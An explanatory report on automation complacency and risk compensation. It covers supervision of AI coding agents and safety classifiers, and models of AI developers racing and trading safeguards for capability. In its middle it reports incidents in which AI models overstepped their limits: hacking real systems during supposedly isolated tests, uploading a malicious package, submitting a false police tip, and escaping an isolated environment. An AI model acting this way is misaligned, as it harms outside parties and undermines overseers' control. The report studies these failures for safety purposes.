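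Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone still has to notice if an alarm stops working, and an operator is unlikely to check one that has worked for years. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

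Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. When operators ran a process by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm knows much less about the state of the plant, and has probably lost some skill from lack of practice. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault. For example, if a tank leaks slowly, an automatic valve can let in more liquid to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to control.

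Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or giving them time on a simulator. She warned against making the system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In a later paper, also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch concluded that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved.

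Practice in taking over does not necessarily make people watch more closely. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also describes automation bias, a related problem in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or miss something because the computer didn't point it out. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second checker may help less than managers expect. Handing control back to the operator from time to time seems to work better, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency.

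### When a more reliable system lets through more failures

Suppose an automatic controller fails on one shift in 100, and an attentive operator catches 90% of the failures. Engineers then make the controller five times as reliable.

| Controller fails on | Operator catches | A failure goes uncaught on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 shift in 100 | 90% | 1 shift in 1,000 |
| 1 shift in 500 | 90% | 1 shift in 5,000 |
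| 1 shift in 500 | 40% | about 1 shift in 830 |
| 1 shift in 5,000 | 0% | 1 shift in 5,000 |

If the operator stayed as alert as before, uncaught failures would fall by 80%. If he now catches only 40% of failures, because he so rarely sees one, uncaught failures rise by 20%, which is an offset of 125%. But the harm from his inattention is limited, because at worst he catches no failures. Even then, uncaught failures are rarer than they were at first once the controller is more than ten times as reliable as it was.

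However, each uncaught failure may do more damage if the operator has also forgotten how to limit it. According to slides on automation published by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Levees can similarly make floods less frequent but worse.

### A month in a partly automated car

Researchers can use partly automated cars to study how drivers' attention changes over time. These cars steer themselves along the lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people such cars and filmed them driving.

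*Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* describes the first trial, in which 20 volunteers drove either a Land Rover with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system could also steer. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove unaided.

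Only ten of those volunteers had Pilot Assist. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) analysed those ten again with 19 more. They divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo had updated the software twice during the research. They measured the share of driving time on motorways and similar roads that people spent on distracting activities, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

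| Group | Unaided, weeks 1–2 | Unaided, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, and more distracted with it in the last two. This fits the idea that drivers watch an unfamiliar system closely and relax once it has proved reliable. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. Hands-off driving was much less consistent. Group A drove this way for 6.2% of its time with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks, and group B almost never did.

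The figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total during the last two weeks of the trial, so its 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Group A's increase was not statistically significant.

Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first, so some of the distraction recorded with the system on may have happened anyway. Group B's figures fit this explanation. Its distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, but its distraction across all driving fell slightly, from about 12% of the time to 11%. In group C, which used the system far more, overall distraction stayed roughly level, at 22% to 23%. The trial therefore gives some evidence that people pay less attention while the system is on, but weaker evidence that having the system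 makes them more distracted overall.

The researchers had also trained the groups differently. They mostly told groups A and B about the system's limits, while for group C they emphasised its benefits and demonstrated it before letting people try it. This may have encouraged group C to trust the system sooner. But group C also had newer software and drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups, so Reagan and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

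Other research generally finds that attention falls. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 studies and concluded that drivers are less attentive and less aware of their surroundings when they use partial automation. The evidence on their engagement and mental workload was mixed. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers and found signs of the skill loss that Bainbridge predicted, although interviews can't measure its extent.

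### What drivers learned from reminders

Most partly automated cars remind drivers to pay attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, the car measured attention only by detecting whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it detected no turning, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and its automated steering stayed off for the rest of the trip.

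The drivers covered 12,161 miles with the system on and received 3,858 reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel around a first reminder rose by 33 percentage points. The drivers had learned to respond before the car escalated its reminders, and many then went back to what they had been doing.

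Judged only by the escalated warnings, the drivers would seem to have become more attentive. The first reminders were also a poor measure of attention. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so an attentive driver could get one, and an inattentive driver could avoid one by moving the wheel in time. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that the effect on safety is hard to judge. Short lapses are less dangerous than long ones, but if they become frequent enough, the attention between them may be of little use.

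This behaviour is only partly automation complacency. A driver whose eyes wander from an empty road probably hasn't decided to look away, but one who answers a reminder and goes back to his phone is taking an avoidable risk. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers said they thought such activities were safer with the system on than without it. Their behaviour is ordinary risk compensation if they are right, and closer to the lulling effect if they overrate the system. The cameras recorded what people did but not why, so these trials can't separate the three explanations.

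### Little sign of fewer crashes

Partial automation could still make driving safer if it prevented more crashes than the lost attention caused. IIHS (2024) reported little evidence that it prevents crashes. Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crash rates in 17 states for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with partial automation ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. But most of that benefit seemed to come from other equipment, since Rogues with only collision warnings and emergency braking already had 49% fewer of these crashes.

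The remaining difference was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation. This suggests that something else about the cars or their owners was responsible. Cicchino identified headlights as one likely cause. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which the car left its lane.

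These results are not evidence that partial automation causes crashes. The records don't show whether a driver had switched the system on, and most drivers use it only occasionally. Suppose they use it for a tenth of their miles and it halves their crashes during those miles. Their total crashes would fall by only 5%, and a change that small in either direction is easy to miss. The cars were also 5 to 11 years old, and newer systems may work better. The study gives no reason to think that partial automation makes up for lost attention, but it can't show how much harm the lost attention does.

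### Near misses

Even a reliable system sometimes gives a warning, when something goes wrong and luck prevents harm. For example, a river might stop rising ten centimetres below the top of a levee. People could take this as a sign of danger or as proof that the levee works.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and people working for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who had failed. In a summary for *Management Insights* (2008), the two researchers compare this with NASA's experience before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam debris had regularly struck shuttles during launch, and each safe return appears to have made engineers and managers less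 worried about the foam.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told everyone about the chance of a failure and also gave some people a paragraph describing a near miss. Those who read about the near miss were more likely to choose a riskier option.

Relaxing after a harmless foam strike could have been reasonable, because it is some evidence that strikes are harmless. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a foam strike destroys the shuttle 1% of the time or 10% of the time. Their average estimate is 5.5%. One harmless strike should lower it to about 5.3%, and 20 in a row to about 2.2%. A long run of harmless strikes therefore justifies some relaxation, but one or two justify almost none. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of updating did not fully explain their results. People felt safer after a near miss without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

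Later experiments used storms and floods. Newswise describes research from 2011 in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after near misses. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier discusses a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin. They found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions.

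These experiments relied on imaginary situations, and the effect looks weaker in a real one. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 people in Florida as the hurricane approached in 2019, and 255 of them again months after it had missed the state. Their average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, but their estimates of the likelihood of a flood did not change significantly. That fits Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between feeling safer and thinking that the danger has shrunk. But people would be unusually worried with a hurricane approaching, so the small fall may only be a return to normal.

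Managers can affect whether people notice near misses. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that a study of NASA by Peter Madsen and others found that staff recognised near misses more often when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running programs, have a job much like that of Bainbridge's operators. The AI company Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve every file change and command, as *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Anthropic found that people got used to clicking "approve". *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

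In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure by itself shows that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people check less, or that the agent now makes fewer bad requests.

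A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, a software company that described Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which judges whether each command is safe, stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

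Complacency could explain why the share of dangerous commands people caught fell from 17% to 5%, but so could tiredness. The decline is only a small part of the problem, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving everything, or they may not have understood what many of the commands would do. A short break might restore the attention lost during a session, but it wouldn't help someone who can't recognise a dangerous command.

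Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This suggests that they read plans much more carefully than individual commands. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger, since some probably just wanted the work done differently. Bainbridge argued that a person can't check every decision a fast computer makes, and can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. Reviewing a plan lets the user make that higher-level judgment.

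Anthropic has now made the classifier the default reviewer for most individual and team subscribers. Users may become even less attentive as a result, but the test figures suggest that few more dangerous commands would get through. The classifier alone misses 11% of them, and that share would fall only to about 9.5% if a user still checked every command and caught 13.6% of those the classifier missed. A user without the classifier misses 86%.

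This comparison holds only if the dangerous commands in real use resemble those in the test. A kind of dangerous command that the classifier wasn't built to recognise could get past it every time, and a person who has stopped looking won't catch it either. The agent may also do more work unsupervised. Anthropic says that auto mode makes it practical to leave Claude running for hours, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. More work creates more chances for error, but the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the classifier missed more of them than the user used to.

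The system calls the user back when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user must then start approving requests by hand when something may be wrong, and with less recent practice than before. Anthropic's comparison between people and the classifier does not measure how well people do in that situation.

Researchers could test whether knowing about a safeguard makes people check less by giving everyone the same agent and classifier, but telling only a random half that the classifier exists. They could then insert harmless commands that look dangerous and count how many each half approves. If the informed half approved more, the difference would measure how much less people check when they know about the classifier. Researchers could repeat the test with a label such as "verified safe" to see whether it makes people trust the agent more than the classifier's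 performance justifies.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Developers often test AI models in isolated environments so that mistakes can't harm anyone outside. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which this protection failed. Anthropic had given Claude models hacking tasks and told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

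*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) and other press coverage reported that the incident took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

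These reports show that a test environment meant to be isolated can be connected to the internet without its operators realising in time to prevent harm, and that a model's action on a public website can go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four hacking cases, so a reviewer who read the records closely could presumably have seen what the models were doing.

The published accounts do not show that staff had become complacent. We would need to know how closely people watched these tests, and whether they would have watched more closely if they had not believed the tests were isolated. Attentive engineers also make configuration errors. The two months before the police learned of the false tip include both the time Anthropic took to notice it and the time it took to report it, and the accounts do not give enough detail to separate the two.

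At least three explanations could fit the same events. Staff may have stopped looking because earlier tests had gone well, which would be automation complacency. They may have checked the records less because they overestimated how well the tests were isolated, as in the lulling effect. Or the models may have produced far more records than anyone could read. The company could begin to separate these explanations by comparing how often reviewers examined tests they believed were isolated with how often they examined tests they knew had internet access. If they examined the supposedly isolated tests less often, that would not prove they made a mistake, since it is sensible to spend more time on tests that could hurt someone.

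The false tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the unintended actions minimal. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that such an outcome could easily have reassured managers. Anthropic instead suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If the suspension works, a model can no longer reach a real website during those tests, even when nobody is watching, but someone still has to check that the connection is off.

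## Whether better safeguards lead AI developers to take more risk

If better safeguards make a disaster less likely, an AI developer may build more capable systems or release them sooner, just as a driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple mathematical model of this choice. In the model, more safety work can make a catastrophe more likely even though the developer fully understands the danger.

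### A developer choosing how far to go

Trammell models a single developer that picks a level of capability, C, which covers both how powerful its AI is and how widely people use it. Others have already done an amount of safety work, S. The chance that the world survives the AI is e^(−C/S). This chance is 100% when C is zero and falls as C grows, but more slowly when S is large.

If the world survives, the developer gets a benefit of C + k. A catastrophe counts as zero, so k measures how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The developer chooses C to make this product as large as possible:

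e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the benefit at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer gains by adding capability until the two rates are equal, which gives

C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. At that choice,

chance of survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

The table uses k = 1.

| Safety work S | Capability chosen C | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C had stayed as in the row above |
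|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |

If the developer's capability stayed the same, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would lower the risk of catastrophe by 17.2 percentage points, from about 39% to 22%. But the developer triples its capability, and the risk rises by 13.4 points, an offset of about 178%. The developer is still better off by its own standards, like the fast driver in the earlier speed example, because its expected benefit rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

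Much of the result comes from the first row. With S = 1, the AI is so dangerous that the developer prefers to build nothing, so there is no risk for safety work to reduce. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do today.

The effect of safety work also depends on k. If the developer thinks life without AI is just as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, k is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell considers a positive k more likely.

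### Caps, delays and overrated safeguards

The model so far assumes that the developer gains without limit from more capability. Suppose instead that capability beyond C = 3 is of no use to it. The developer already chooses C = 3 when S = 4. If safety work doubles again to S = 8, the developer stays at C = 3, where without the cap it would have chosen 7, and the chance of survival rises to e^(−3/8), or 69%. Beyond S = 4, the developer no longer offsets extra safety work by adding capability.

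Safety work can therefore raise the risk at first and lower it later. Trammell thinks this explains why air travel became so much safer. Flying as recklessly as possible would save an airline's passengers very little time or money, so airlines have little reason to fly more dangerously when planes become safer. A racing driver can nearly always gain by going slightly faster, which may be why the evidence of risk compensation is so much stronger in NASCAR. In reality, the benefits of taking more risk probably shrink gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point, so Trammell would expect a developer always to offset at least a little of the added safety by taking more risk.

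Delays also reduce risk, because a developer can't triple its capability the day after a safety researcher publishes a new method. If it releases a system with C = 1 in the meantime, that system carries a 22% risk instead of 39%. But the delay makes compensation hard to detect. A researcher who sees no change in companies' plans a month after publishing a paper can't conclude that there will be none.

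A developer that overestimates a safety improvement compensates more, which is called the lulling effect. Suppose safety work rises only from 2 to 2.2, but the developer thinks it has doubled to 4. It chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 26%. If it had judged the improvement correctly, it would have chosen C = 1.2, and the chance would have fallen only to 58%.

A developer that has always believed its systems to be twice as safe as they are takes more risk from the start, but in the version without a cap, this error doesn't change whether further safety work helps or harms.

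### Whether developers are holding back

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that casual readers of Trammell's article would assume risk compensation must be large for AI. Developers take more risk in response to better safeguards only if the danger was holding them back. He didn't think it was doing so in 2024, and he thought it plausible that it never would. A developer already going as fast as it can won't speed up when safeguards improve, so safety work makes it safer.

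He also argued that a lot of technical safety work is valuable because it informs people about risk. This matters most when companies disagree about how large the risk is. If four companies think a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth thinks the chance is 1%, the fifth may release it. Evidence that persuades the fifth company that the risk is too high prevents the release without making the system safer.

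In Trammell's model, such evidence can raise the chance of survival. Suppose S is really 2, but the developer thinks it is 4 and chooses C = 3, which gives a 22% chance of survival. A test that reveals the true figure leads the developer to cut C to 1, and the chance rises to 61%. But accurate information can also lower the chance of survival. If S is really 4 and the developer thinks it is 2, a reassuring test leads it to raise C from 1 to 3, and the chance falls from 78% to 47%. Testing therefore protects people most reliably when developers underestimate the danger, as many safety researchers believe they do.

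Trammell agreed that developers were mostly not holding back at the time, but thought this could well change once companies could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. He wrote that if most safety work really did act like testing, the worry about compensation could be a reason to keep it that way. He also added to the article that it was not obvious to him whether the effect is a big deal for AI, and said he didn't know enough about the AI case to have much of an opinion. He used his model to argue that large compensation is possible, without estimating its size.

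Another critic replied that companies and outside safety researchers may want much the same things and disagree mainly about the facts. Trammell accepted that factual disagreements could matter more than differences in what the two groups want, but answered that they change the model's results mainly if they are about how much a given piece of safety work reduces the risk.

### The dangerous valley

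A developer may also accept a risk that is bad for everyone else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley" problem. When an AI system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer won't release it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. When it is very safe, a release does little harm. In between, it can be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society to want it released. Safety work leaves society worse off if it brings a system to this middle level and no further.

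Trammell's formula can show how wide such a valley might be. Suppose k is still 1 for the developer but 9 for society, which has more to lose. Both gain equally from capability, which is again useful only up to C = 3.

| Safety work S | Chance of survival | Expected value to the developer | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no release) | 100% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.2 | 6.1 |
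| 4 | 47% | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 69% | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| 16 | 83% | 3.3 | 9.9 |

The developer is better off at every step, while society is worse off than with no AI until S reaches about 10.4. If safety researchers expect to get well beyond that point, the valley is a reason to delay the release rather than abandon the research. Guest and colleagues similarly expect that governments and companies can manage the problem well enough for safety work to be very beneficial.

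Their remedies change the release decision instead of the amount of safety work. A government could require a licence to develop or release the riskiest systems, or companies could agree in advance to share extremely large profits so that each has less to gain from a risky release. Better security would also stop a reckless group from stealing a system and releasing it. They add that the valley can appear before release, because a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous while the company is still training it.

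### Races between developers

Competition gives developers another reason to respond to better safeguards by moving faster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential race model that Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors published in 2016. Each firm can cut safety to improve its chance of winning, but if the winner's AI causes a disaster, every firm loses everything. When one firm cuts safety, it encourages the others to do the same, even though all of them might prefer a slower race.

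Robert Trager, Nick Emery-Xu and others have since built several models of risky technology races. One is about how firms' spending on safety changes when they don't know each other's capabilities. Another lets rivals learn more by waiting before they use a risky technology, and a third covers subsidies for safety. Trammell thinks this research suggests that risk compensation is generally a bigger worry in a race than with a single developer.

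However, a shared danger can make rivals restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete stop to top speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant fraction g of top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

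The firms may race at top speed for ever, or "pace" themselves by rising no faster than the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh work out which of these can last when each firm acts in its own interest. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If the danger above the threshold is constant, the firms can't sustain pacing when it is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing for ever is not stable when it is above (1 − g)α. Between these values, either can last. With α = 2 and β = 1, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their own illustrations, the limits are:

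| Speed of safety progress g | Pacing can't last if the danger is below | Racing can't last if the danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose g is 0.5 and the danger of going above the threshold is 1.2, measured as a rate in the model's own unit of time. The firms can pace themselves and face no risk. Then a new safeguard cuts that danger to 0.4, and neither firm can rely on the other to hold back. If they race forever at this lower level of danger, a disaster is certain to happen eventually, so the safeguard has increased their risk.

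But suppose that safety research also speeds up, so that g rises to 0.9. A danger of 0.4 is then enough to make the firms pace themselves again. In this model, safety work supports restraint when it raises the level of AI that companies can build safely, but it can undermine restraint when it makes exceeding that level less dangerous. Real research may do both at once, and real companies don't know where the threshold is.

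Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart and may suspect that its rival will never stop. If firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The paper opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined in.

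In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to model three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a rule that sets the same research effort for all of them. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. If every racing company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

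The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, in this model a large increase in safety effort achieves much less than a limit on speed. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in the model each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

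### An experiment with an imaginary race

All these models assume that people weigh danger against advantage consistently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

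Choosing Unsafe raised a player's own risk of a setback, a risk that applied if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

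The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Unsafe choices were common in every group. They seemed more common in the 10% group, but the difference was not significant from the second round on.

Going from 90% to 60% acts as a safeguard that removes a third of the danger, and players did not take more risk in response. This is some evidence against risk compensation. It also fits Cotton-Barratt's objection, since people who already choose Unsafe much of the time have less restraint to give up.

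The other player's behavior seemed to matter more. In the fullest versions of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risk than those who were ahead, though that result was less consistent. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

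The experiment also leaves out the most important feature of a catastrophe, that it would hurt everyone, because each player risked only his own setback. A company director would presumably take more care over a decision that could kill millions of people than a volunteer takes in a game, but the director would also have far more money at stake.

If companies behave like these players, a company slowed down by a safeguard that its competitors don't have would fall behind and might then accept more risk to catch up. A safeguard that every company must adopt would avoid this.

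### Policies that look at competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to the risk their models add beyond what competitors' models already pose.

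OpenAI's framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic likewise said it might lower its requirements, because its contribution to the risk would be small, and that it would then press the US government to regulate. The other companies' wording was often vaguer, and some mentioned only publicly available models or tools.

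The reasoning makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get full instructions for a weapon from one AI model, a second model's refusal may protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues point out that the terrorist may not know about the first model, or may get further by using both. The reasoning works even less well for accidents. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with the same independent chance nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

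Companies would also have to judge a rival's model from outside, and they already find it hard to assess their own. Small increases in risk add up, so if six companies each accept an extra 0.5% because it looks minor compared with the rest, together they add about 3%.

A company that relaxed its safeguards for this reason would be responding to a rival's weak safeguards, whereas risk compensation usually means responding to one's own strong ones. But if one company releases a more dangerous model because it trusts its safeguards too much, others may have grounds to relax theirs, which could spread the effects of compensation. The policies show that companies expect their precautions to depend on what competitors do, which is an assumption of the race models. They don't show how often any company has used these provisions.

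### Pauses and delayed releases

By the second half of 2026, OpenAI was holding back at least some of its work because of the danger. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had slowed down after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards, and said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays".

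OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company has since trained its frontier models without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also records that the company held back a new model over safety concerns.

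A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents it proposes may fall well short of what a nuclear regulator would expect.

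This restraint suggests that Trammell's condition may now hold, at least at OpenAI, though this is an inference because no company has published how fast it would go if safety were no concern. OpenAI is giving up some capability to avoid danger, so a better safeguard could lead it to regain some of that capability. OpenAI more or less describes this process when it says its largest run must wait until it has validated its safeguards.

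Even so, developers may be holding back too little for safety work to backfire. In Trammell's model, extra risk-taking is likely to outweigh a safeguard's benefit only if developers are operating far below the level they would choose if there were no danger. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and the August pause covered only part of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping. If companies are close to full speed, most of a new safeguard's benefit should remain.

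The restraint was partly a reaction to failed safeguards. That is risk compensation in reverse, as when Henderson slowed down while his daughter's seat belt was off. It supports the view that developers adjust to the danger they perceive, but it can't show how much of a safety improvement they would offset by taking more risk.

Some safeguards also leave a developer with less computing power for building a more capable model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Trammell assumes that safety work is free for the developer, so the offset should be smaller when safeguards use up computing power.

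### Safeguards as a reason to go ahead

The clearest evidence of risk compensation would be a company saying it had released a more dangerous model because of a safeguard, but this report found no company that had said so. The closest statement came from Anthropic in August 2026, when OpenAI announced its pause. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

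Anthropic gave a safeguard as a reason not to hold back, though it was explaining why it would continue its work, not why it would release a particular model. Its models may have been safer than OpenAI's, as it claimed. But over the next two months it reported incidents in which Claude models acted on real systems and websites, so the guardrails had not prevented all such behaviour.

Safety frameworks formally tie model releases to safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, so better safeguards allow it to release such a model. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", an even higher level, in cybersecurity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the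 company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The sequence is consistent with new safeguards having made the launch possible, but doesn't establish that they did.

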